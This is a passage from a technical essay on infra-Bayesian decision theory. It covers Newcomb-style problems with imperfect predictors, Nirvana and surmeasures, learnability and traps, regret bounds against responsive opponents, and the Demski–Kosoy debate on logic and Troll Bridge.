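To see why, suppose the agent follows $\pi^*$ in every round. By pseudocausality, any false prediction that makes a round worse than it should be also has some chance of leading to a contradiction. Let $a<1$ be the highest probability of avoiding a contradiction in such a round. After $m$ of these rounds, at most $a^m$ of the probability is left, and the missing probability counts as no loss. If $m$ is large, very little probability remains to contribute to the loss, and if $m$ is small, the bad rounds hardly affect the average over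 many rounds.

### A predictor that errs once in a hundred

The full-box version becomes pseudocausal if Omega sometimes makes a mistake. Suppose Omega still fills the box with probability 1% when the agent would take both boxes on seeing it full. An agent can now get \$1,001,000 by luck, so let that be a loss of 0. Then \$1,000,000 is a loss of about 0.001 and \$1,000 is a loss of about 0.999.

If the agent's policy is (both, one) and Omega falsely predicts (both, both), the box is empty 99% of the time. In the other 1% it is full and the agent takes only that box, which contradicts the prediction, so this probability is removed. The expected loss for one round is $0.99\times0.999\approx0.989$. An agent that follows (both, both) has the same expected loss for one round, since it gets \$1,000 in 99% of cases and \$1,001,000 in the rest.

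Over several rounds, the contradictions accumulate only for (both, one). If Omega mispredicts this policy in $m$ of $n$ rounds, the average loss is

$$0.99^m\cdot\frac{0.999\,m+0.001\,(n-m)}{n}.$$

The first factor is the probability that no contradiction has occurred, and the fraction is the average loss in that case. The agent has to consider the worst value of $m$:

| Rounds | (both, one), mispredicted every time | (both, one), worst case | (both, both), worst case |
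|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | Almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

In a long game, constant misprediction almost certainly leads to a contradiction, so it is no longer the worst case. Over 1,000 rounds, the worst case has about 100 false predictions, which leave a 37% chance of no contradiction. By 100,000 rounds, even one false prediction would lower the expected loss, so the worst case is a correct prediction every time. The model then assigns (both, one) its true loss of 0.001.

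The policy (both, one) takes the lead in the second round, by an amount that depends on the error rate. If Omega errs once in a million times, the lead after two rounds is about one millionth, and the worst-case loss takes about 10 million rounds to fall to 0.037. The number of rounds needed is inversely proportional to the error rate, and with a perfect Omega the loss never falls that far.

This difference between a perfect predictor and an almost perfect one may look like a defect. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, a paper in *Erkenntnis*, argues that it is irrational to think the predictor's infallibility matters, and attributes the idea to a well-documented cognitive illusion. In the original problem with an opaque box, the infra-Bayesian agent takes one box with either kind of predictor, which fits the paper's view. It treats the two predictors differently only when a false prediction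 can keep it from seeing the evidence that the prediction was false. Aryal and colleagues didn't test that case. They built their agent for stateless problems, where it observes nothing before it chooses.

Another way to break the tie is to make a contradiction more valuable relative to everything else. Suppose that a contradiction is worth 1 and that ordinary utilities run from 0 to $x$. For hypotheses made of ordinary probability distributions, allowing false predictions doesn't change the value of any policy if

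$$\text{chance of a contradiction}\;\ge\;x\cdot d.$$

Here $d$ measures how much the false prediction changes what happens, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With a 1% error rate, a false prediction in the full-box version has a 1% chance of leading to a contradiction, and it replaces a guaranteed \$1,000,000 with a different outcome, so $d=1$. An agent with $x=0.01$ would therefore prefer (both, one) even in a single round. But an agent that values contradictions this highly is also more inclined to take an action merely because its hypothesis assigns it a low probability. If Omega is perfect, the chance of a contradiction is zero, so no positive $x$ is small enough to produce this preference.

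### Noise that the predictor foresees

Another option, which Kosoy described on AXRP, is to add the noise to the agent. As in the infra-Bayesian version of Troll Bridge, a biased coin occasionally reverses the agent's intention. In the agent's model, Omega first predicts the intention. After the coin flip, Omega fills the box or leaves it empty depending on the action that would result.

Suppose the agent intends to take only the large box if it sees that the box is full, but Omega predicts that it intends to take both. Usually the coin changes nothing and the large box stays empty. When the coin reverses the intention, Omega concludes that the agent will take only the large box, and fills it. The agent then sees a full box and has an intention that contradicts the prediction, even though the coin will make it take both.

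This works because what Omega puts in the box depends on the coin. If the agent's action alone were random, a false prediction would still leave the box empty every time, however much noise was added. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised this difficulty before Kosoy explained the role of the coin.

If the coin reverses 1% of intentions, the noise also costs the agent about \$10,000 a round on average, because even a correctly predicted agent finds an empty box in 1% of rounds. Kosoy observed that learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway, but called the solution a little hacky and saw no deep reason for it.

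### Infinitesimal chances

Diffractor and Kosoy (2020), who have contradictions lead to Nirvana, give a solution that needs no actual noise. Suppose again that an agent has the policy (both, one) and Omega falsely predicts (both, both). This environment has infinite value at any positive error rate. If the error rate is exactly zero, the value drops to \$1,000 and this environment becomes the worst case.

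To prevent the drop, Diffractor and Kosoy replace ordinary measures with surmeasures. A surmeasure also labels each history that ends in Nirvana as possible or impossible, and a history can be possible even if its probability is zero. Such a history is treated as having an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Multiplying this probability by an infinite reward gives infinite value, so the false prediction can no longer be the worst case, and the agent takes one box.

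Surmeasures are part of a classification of hypotheses by how the agent's policy can affect the outcome. A *causal* hypothesis is a belief function that could come from a set of ordinary environments, which respond only to actions, and it may include Nirvana. A *pseudocausal* hypothesis has no Nirvana and meets a condition much like the one above. If it allows an outcome measure under one policy, it must also allow that measure under any other policy that could have produced every history to which the measure gives positive probability. An *acausal* hypothesis also has no Nirvana but doesn't have to meet this condition, so the outcome can depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

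The natural belief function for the full-box version is acausal. Under (both, both), it allows only one outcome, in which the agent sees an empty box and takes both. Under (both, one), it allows only a full box and \$1,000,000. But an agent following (both, one) would also take both boxes if it saw an empty one, so the pseudocausal condition would add that outcome to those allowed under (both, one), lowering the policy's worst case from \$1,000,000 to \$1,000.

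Adding Nirvana in the right places turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into an equivalent causal one. Doing the same for an acausal hypothesis requires infinitesimal chances of Nirvana, which Kosoy told AXRP complicates the mathematics a lot. For example, the usual way of measuring distance between measures no longer works, because it would place a measure with a tiny chance of Nirvana close to one with none. The method also depends on the reward being infinite, since an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward could not outweigh a real loss.

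One can avoid all this by using the acausal belief function directly, without deriving it from environments. Under that function, (both, one) leads to \$1,000,000, and the agent chooses accordingly. But this changes the explanation of how the policy makes a difference. In a pseudocausal hypothesis, the agent's actions rule out the histories they contradict. In an acausal one, the environment can respond to the policy before the agent acts, and the hypothesis has to specify that response correctly for each policy.

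### Is this the untaken-action problem again?

An agent that follows (both, both) finds an empty box and takes \$1,000 in every round. To do better, it needs to know what Omega would do if the agent were willing to leave the \$1,000 behind, but it never gets evidence about this because its policy keeps it from seeing a full box. An agent that always takes the \$5 is in a very similar position, since it never learns what the \$10 is worth. The remedy in both cases is a little randomness, which gives the missing situation a positive probability.

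But the agent's infra-Bayesian hypothesis here is true. The hypothesis is only that Omega will make some prediction and that the agent's actions will never contradict it, which holds for a perfect Omega. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the agent mistakenly expects the \$10 to be worth almost nothing. The loss of 0.999 for (both, one) is the most the agent could lose if the hypothesis is true. The actual loss of 0 is within that limit, but the hypothesis is too weak to guarantee it.

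Experience also affects the two cases differently. If the agent takes the \$10 once and its beliefs respond normally, it learns that the \$10 is worth more. An agent that keeps to (both, one) will find \$1,000,000 in the box every round. But under this hypothesis, the worst case for the next round is still an empty box, because Omega may predict a different policy each time. Even with enough evidence, the agent can't use it without another hypothesis that connects its policy to the contents of the box.

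As in the untaken-action problem, a policy can prevent the observations that would count against it. But trying the other policy isn't enough to fix this failure. With a perfect Omega, the contradictions that correct a false prediction occur only in the agent's model, when it compares policies, and never in its experience. If the model assigns them zero probability, more data won't change the comparison.

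People disagree about whether we should expect an agent to succeed here. Any agent fails at some problem designed to punish it, so decision theorists look for a condition that makes a problem fair. On AXRP, Kosoy cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a problem is fair if the outcome depends on the agent's actions and not on the algorithm that produced them. Basic infra-Bayesianism also requires that the environment not punish the agent for what it would do in situations of probability zero. Kosoy thought this might be good enough but wasn't sure.

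Kosoy later leaned towards accepting the restriction, because a learning agent should drop a hypothesis when it observes something that the hypothesis rules out completely. To follow a policy for a situation of probability zero, the agent would have to keep acting on the hypothesis after such an observation. A critic replied that a learning agent should still be able to solve these problems, and took the failure as a sign that Nirvana only returns the answer that the modeller has put in. Kosoy suspects that no such learner can exist, but hasn't proved an impossibility theorem.

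## Whether an agent can learn what its policies would do

An infra-Bayesian agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and refuses to pay the XOR blackmailer if someone gives it the right hypothesis. Diffractor called this cheating, in a sense, and thought it much more interesting to ask whether an agent with a broad prior could learn the answer by facing the same problem repeatedly.

### Regret against a hypothesis

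Diffractor and Kosoy measure learning by a form of regret that compares whole policies. For a policy $\pi$, a belief function $\Theta$ and a utility function $U$, it is

$$R(\pi,\Theta,U)=\max_{\pi^*}\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Theta(\pi^*)}[U]-\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Theta(\pi)}[U].$$

Both terms are worst cases, so regret under the hypothesis is the most that any policy guarantees minus what $\pi$ guarantees. Under the correct belief function for Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes has a regret of \$999,000 a round.

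An agent that starts without knowing which hypothesis holds will make mistakes early on. To keep these from deciding the matter, Diffractor and Kosoy use a discounted utility, $U_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_n\gamma^n r_n$, where $r_n$ is the reward in round $n$ and lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is 0.99999, the first 100 rounds carry only about 0.1% of the total weight. A class of hypotheses $\Theta_1,\Theta_2,\dots$ is learnable if there are policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, such that

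$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}R(\pi_\gamma,\Theta_i,U_\gamma)=0\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The same policies have to work for every hypothesis in the class, because nobody tells the agent which one is true.

If a class of hypotheses is learnable, the agent doesn't need a special learning algorithm, because policies that are optimal for a prior also learn the class as long as the prior gives every hypothesis some weight. For example, suppose there are two hypotheses with weights of 90% and 10%, and some learner has a regret of 0.01 under each. Its average regret is 0.01, and the optimal policy's average can't be higher. Regret is never negative, so even if all of the optimal policy's regret falls on the less probable hypothesis, its regret there is at most $0.01/0.1=0.1$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the learner's regret goes to zero, and so does this bound.

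Such an agent explores only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 a round, and the agent thinks a new button has a 1% chance of giving 1 a round and a 99% chance of giving nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, pressing the button once loses about 0.5 on average and gains about 5, so the agent presses it. If there were also a 2% chance that the button ended all reward forever, pressing it would lose about 10 more on average, and the agent would leave it alone. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski favours this kind of exploration for his own theory too.

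### Mistakes that can't be undone

A class of hypotheses is not learnable if it contains traps, which are mistakes that deprive the agent of a substantial part of all its future reward. Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors and can never come back. Under one hypothesis, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every round and the right door leads to nothing. Under the other, the rewards are swapped. Whichever door the agent picks, its regret is 1 under one of the hypotheses, however patient it is.

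Predictors can set traps too. In the repeated counterfactual mugging where Omega is either honest or a cheat, an agent that pays will learn which the first time the coin lands heads, and on average it loses only \$100 before then. An agent that always refuses never learns, but it isn't trapped, because it could start paying. Suppose instead that Omega either deals only with agents that have never refused or is an opposite predictor that rewards only agents that have never paid, and the agent doesn't know which. Its first answer permanently rules out one of the two rewards, so no policy does well on both hypotheses.

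Demski wrote in 2021 that the conditions for learnability in infra-Bayesianism were still very much an open question. Kosoy agreed that they needed more work but thought the absence of traps was clearly enough for learnability, and gave a simple case.

### One arm for each hypothesis

In Kosoy's case, time is divided into episodes, nothing carries over from one episode to the next, and the agent has a finite list of hypotheses. It can then treat the hypotheses as the arms of a slot machine and use Exp3, a standard algorithm for choosing between arms when an adversary may set the rewards:

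1. For each hypothesis, the agent works out which policy has the best guarantee for one episode.
2. At the start of an episode, it picks a hypothesis at random, favouring those with higher weights, and follows that hypothesis's policy until the episode ends.
3. It then raises the weight of the hypothesis it picked, by more if the reward was high and by more if it had been unlikely to pick that hypothesis.

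Over $T$ episodes with $N$ arms, Exp3 falls short of the best single arm by an amount of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$. If one of the hypotheses is true, its policy earns at least the guaranteed amount on average in every episode, so the agent earns nearly that much. With 10 hypotheses and 100,000 episodes, the shortfall is about 0.015 per episode, ignoring a constant factor.

The agent still learns by trying policies, but it tries at most 10 of them, even if 1,024 are available. The drawback is that it never tries a policy that no hypothesis recommends.

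The method also works with a predictor, as long as the predictor responds to the policy the agent picked for that episode. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies environments that change with the policy an agent uses, explicitly assumes that when a learner draws its policy at random, the environment responds to the policy drawn and not to the mixture. If the predictor responded to the mixture, or to the agent's policy in later episodes, a trial of one policy would no longer show the results of that policy alone.

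### Learners that compare actions

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that a learner which estimates values for actions can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows it. Their version of Newcomb's problem shows that this restriction can reduce the agent's reward. If the agent's policy takes one box with probability $p$, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability $p$. Taking one box gives a reward of 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, while taking both gives 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty.

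For any fixed $p$, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the policy earns $5+5p$ on average, so the best policy is to take one box every time. The only ratifiable policy is to take both every time. A learner that keeps exploring and has accurate estimates can settle only on that policy, which earns 5 a round instead of 10.

We can express the difference using $V(\pi,\pi')$, the value of following $\pi$ in an environment that has responded to $\pi'$. The learner holds $\pi'$ fixed and looks for a better $\pi$, whereas the best policy maximises $V(\pi,\pi)$. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes maximising $V(\pi,\pi)$ the goal of learning, and treats ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which $V$ does not depend on $\pi'$.

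Bell and colleagues show that a learner that stops exploring has to satisfy only the weaker condition that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that doesn't randomise meets this condition, including always taking one box. A learner can therefore settle on one box and earn 10 a round, provided it wrongly believes that taking both would pay less. Given its policy, taking both would actually pay 15. Here the untaken-action problem helps the learner, because correcting the false belief would eventually halve its reward.

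Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in, and the agent gets 10 if it is in the other one. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, for an average of 5. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate and explores with a small probability never mixes evenly, so it keeps switching between the cities. Bell and colleagues also construct a game with three actions in which even a learner that randomises more smoothly moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it comes close.

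They don't conclude that anyone should abandon these methods, since most real environments respond only partly to an agent's policy. In their example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so careful driving adds little time to the car's journeys during the experiment. Once other drivers know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take much longer than they did on careful days in the experiment.

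### What low regret leaves unlearned

An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid the failure in Newcomb's problem if one of its hypotheses links its policy to the contents of the box. But a guarantee of low regret covers only the agent's results, so the agent can meet it while holding false beliefs about the policies it doesn't follow.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that several hypotheses may be true at once, because each describes only some features of the world. An agent with low regret against all of them does at least about as well as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose the only true hypothesis in the class guarantees a reward of 0.4 from policy A and allows any outcome under policy B. B would actually bring 0.9, but an agent that follows A forever has no regret and never learns this. It has a reason to try B only if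 some hypothesis guarantees more than 0.4 from B.

Bayesian learning has the same limit. Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent whose prior gives the true environment some probability will eventually predict well what happens under the policy it follows. It may still be wrong about what would have happened under another policy.

The slot-machine test with safe and risky worlds by Aryal and colleagues shows this on a small scale. The reported losses imply that in a risky world the better arm costs 1,000 in 1% of pulls, and that each run lasted 100 rounds. Besides the median shortfalls given earlier, Aryal and colleagues report how often the agents suffered the loss and how badly the unluckiest runs went:

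| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Shortfall, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.040 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, 99% sure of safety | 0.650 | 960 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 40 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, correct prior | 0.015 | 4.8 |

The misinformed Bayesian agent pulls the better arm until it suffers the loss. A loss with a 1% chance on each pull happens at least once in 100 pulls about 63% of the time, which is close to the rate of 0.650 in the table. Thompson sampling, where the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, lowered the rate only to 0.645.

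In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm pays more often and then avoids it, because that arm might cost 1,000. The worse arm behaves the same in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it 99 times gives the agent no evidence about which kind of world it is in. The agent still gets the most that its hypothesis guarantees, so it has no regret in Diffractor and Kosoy's sense, but it earns 0.4 less per round than the best policy for the actual world. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the actual world, and they acknowledge that it still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

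The result depends on putting safe and risky worlds into a single hypothesis. If they were separate hypotheses, each with some weight, a patient enough agent would test the better arm. The "trap bandit" contains no trap in the learning-theory sense, because the round after a loss of 1,000 is the same as any other. An agent that pulled the better arm until its first loss would lose about 960 on average in a risky world. That is far too much in a run of 100 rounds, but only about 0.0001 a round in a run of 10 million.

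### How fast an agent can learn about responsive opponents

The definition of learnability doesn't limit how long learning can take. Appel and Kosoy add a limit by bounding regret after $T$ rounds. In their framework, each model assigns a set of outcome distributions to each action, and an "action" can be a whole policy for one episode. In that case, a model is a belief function for an episode. For example, a model might assign \$1,000,000 to taking one box and \$1,000 to taking both. An agent with low regret against this model has to take one box nearly every time.

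Their analysis extends a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. When each model gives a single distribution for each action, one version of it is

$$\min_{p}\max_{M}\Big\{\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[f^M(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Here $p$ is the agent's randomised choice, $\bar M$ is its current estimate of the world, $f^M(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ under model $M$, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The condition after the colon restricts $M$ to models that the agent could hardly distinguish from its estimate by acting according to $p$. The coefficient is the most expected reward the agent could be losing if one of those models were true. It therefore measures how serious the untaken-action problem is for a given class of models.

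In the environment that rewards one policy out of 1,024, suppose the agent currently expects no policy to earn anything, and a different policy earns 1 in each model. However the agent randomises, there is some policy it picks with probability at most 1/1,024. The model that rewards this policy differs from the agent's estimate by at most 1/1,024 on average. The coefficient stays near its maximum until $\varepsilon^2$ falls below 1/1,024. Since $\varepsilon^2$ is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds, the agent needs about 1,000 rounds.

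Appel and Kosoy use a one-way distance for models that contain sets of distributions, because a loose model can imitate a precise one but not the reverse. The agent gets its estimates from an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, an approach similar to the logical inductor's.

They apply this to episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where an adversary may influence every step. Leaving out logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues, which Kosoy had cited to Demski as an infra-Bayesian result stated in different terms, grew as $T^{2/3}$. Halving the average regret takes eight times as many episodes under the old bound and four times as many under the new one. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on the number of states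 from $S^{3/2}$ to $S$. In that paper, the opponent may look at the learner's policy for the episode before choosing its own, and the learner never sees the opponent's actions.

This opponent could be a predictor, but the result guarantees little in Newcomb's problem. The usual benchmark is the best payoff the learner could guarantee if the opponent always did its worst. The worst Omega leaves the box empty whatever the learner's policy, so that benchmark is only \$1,000 a round. Liu and colleagues use a stricter benchmark that counts only what the opponent has actually done, but a single empty box lowers it to \$1,000.

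Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, uses a benchmark that takes the opponent's response into account:

$$\mathrm{PR}(T)=\max_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^{\pi^*}\big(R_\infty(\pi^*)\big)-V^{\pi_t}(g_t)\Big].$$

Here $g_t$ is what the opponent did in episode $t$, and $R_\infty(\pi^*)$ is how it would have behaved once it had adjusted to $\pi^*$. If Omega adjusts to the agent's policy, taking one box would have earned \$1,000,000, so an agent that always takes both has a regret of \$999,000 per round. Under the more common measure, which holds the opponent's behaviour fixed, the same agent has no regret.

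Arora's algorithm keeps every model that the data haven't ruled out and follows the policy with the highest value under any of them. It keeps to that policy for a stretch of episodes whose maximum length doubles each time, stopping early if the data rule out the model that gave the policy its high value. One pessimistic model can't prevent a good policy from being tried, because a single optimistic model consistent with the data is enough to select it. Regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

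This requires an opponent that responds only to the agent's last few policies. An opponent with unlimited memory can punish one early mistake forever, which makes low regret of this kind impossible. The opponent must also respond smoothly, so that a small change in the policy produces only a small change in the response. An Omega that fills the box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking one box meets this condition, but one with a sharp cutoff at 95% doesn't. Arora also assumes that the learner's observations reveal enough about hidden states to tell the models apart.

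The algorithms of Appel and Kosoy and of Liu and colleagues are too slow to use. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps up to $(HK+1)^S$ tables of predictions for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states, or about $10^{40}$ tables for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps with 10 states. Kosoy told Demski in 2021 that even for ordinary Bayesian learning, fast algorithms with guarantees existed only for limited classes of hypotheses, such as environments with few states. For some rich classes, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time limit, provably no fast algorithm exists. Kosoy hoped to find a useful class in between.

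### Traders or results

Demski and Kosoy debated two standards in the discussion of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*: regret, which depends on the reward an agent gets, and the logical induction criterion, which depends on whether a trader can exploit a market.

Kosoy asked why it should matter that traders could exploit an agent's beliefs if its environment never lets anyone make those trades. On this view, beliefs exist to secure good results, so the standard for beliefs should follow from the standard for decisions. The five-and-ten problem supports Kosoy. The market with the rich trader meets the logical induction criterion even though the agent loses \$5 a round. An agent with low regret against the hypothesis that the \$10 bill is worth \$10 would have to take that bill nearly every time. Demski granted that this was a weakness and said a formal link to practical results would be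 great, but he gave weight to the fact that exploitation arguments keep leading to properties that seem attractive for other reasons.

He also saw an advantage in a market learning more than an infra-Bayesian agent does. A logical inductor eventually learns every regularity that one of its traders can use. As he described infra-Bayesian learning, the agent ends up using only the most useful partial hypothesis. Suppose one true hypothesis guarantees a good reward, and another correctly predicts every third observation but doesn't affect the reward. The agent can have low regret while ignoring the second.

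Demski also wondered whether an infra-Bayesian agent could swing back and forth between hypotheses, as a Bayesian agent can when none of its hypotheses is true. In Gelb's example of swinging predictions, a Bayesian agent assumes that a coin's tosses are independent with a fixed bias, but the coin produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The agent's estimate of the chance of heads moves between about one third and two thirds forever, and at the end of each run it favours the side that is about to stop coming up. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis doesn't have to describe such a sequence fully, but Demski wasn't sure that this rules out similar swings in general.

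They also disagreed about which goals a theory should cover. Demski's example was an agent that only wants a certain button to be pressed at some point, however late. A discounted sum of rewards can't express this goal because it makes a very late press worth almost nothing. Demski argued that an agent using a logical inductor would eventually press the button. The inductor would learn that pressing today makes success certain, so the agent would keep waiting only if the inductor gave a later press an ever higher probability. He didn't think that probability would rise high enough if the button was never pressed.

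Kosoy was sceptical of goals that refer to an unlimited future and wanted to see a theorem. Kosoy said that a theory with all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and a wider range of goals would be convincing, but that logical induction was not such a theory. Demski agreed, though he suspected that a broader theory contains both infra-Bayesianism and logical induction, perhaps a market with a gap between buying and selling prices.

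### Troll Bridge for an agent that doesn't use proofs

Demski's other complaint was that infra-Bayesianism doesn't "respect logic". An agent respects logic in his sense if it gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute, within some limit on proof length. Kosoy asked for a case where an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly for this reason. Demski had none and didn't want to argue that such an agent is defective. He meant that he saw no way to give it the Troll Bridge problem in an interesting form. The Löbian argument works only if proving that crossing is bad lowers the agent's estimate for crossing, and a belief function's values don't depend on proofs.

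The agent can still face a troll that punishes exploration. In the version where chance reverses 1% of the agent's intentions, intending to cross is worth 9.95 and intending to stay is worth 4.95. Suppose the agent begins 99% sure that the bridge always explodes. Testing this belief by crossing deliberately lowers its payoff by about 4.90 if the belief is true and raises it by 5 a round from then on if the belief is false, so the test is worthwhile if the agent cares about more than roughly 100 rounds. The troll leaves the bridge alone because the agent meant to cross, and the agent learns that crossing deliberately is safe. This wouldn't work if the troll also treated a deliberate test as exploration.

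The agent solves this version if judged by reward. Demski found it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian agents and other reinforcement learners would handle problems like Troll Bridge, because they eventually discard any hypothesis that does badly on such problems. But he expected a highly capable agent to use logical reasoning internally, even if logic isn't an explicit part of its learning algorithm. A bound on regret doesn't explain how that reasoning would get past the proof.

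Kosoy handles logic by treating computation as part of the environment, an approach called Turing reinforcement learning. The agent can run programs and observe their outputs, and its hypotheses describe how those outputs relate to the physical world. A theorem prover's output would then be another observation, and a hypothesis could link a proof that crossing is bad to an explosion on the bridge. Neither of them worked out whether the Löbian argument would return in that setting. Kosoy suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of what is provable, but didn't know what the result would be.
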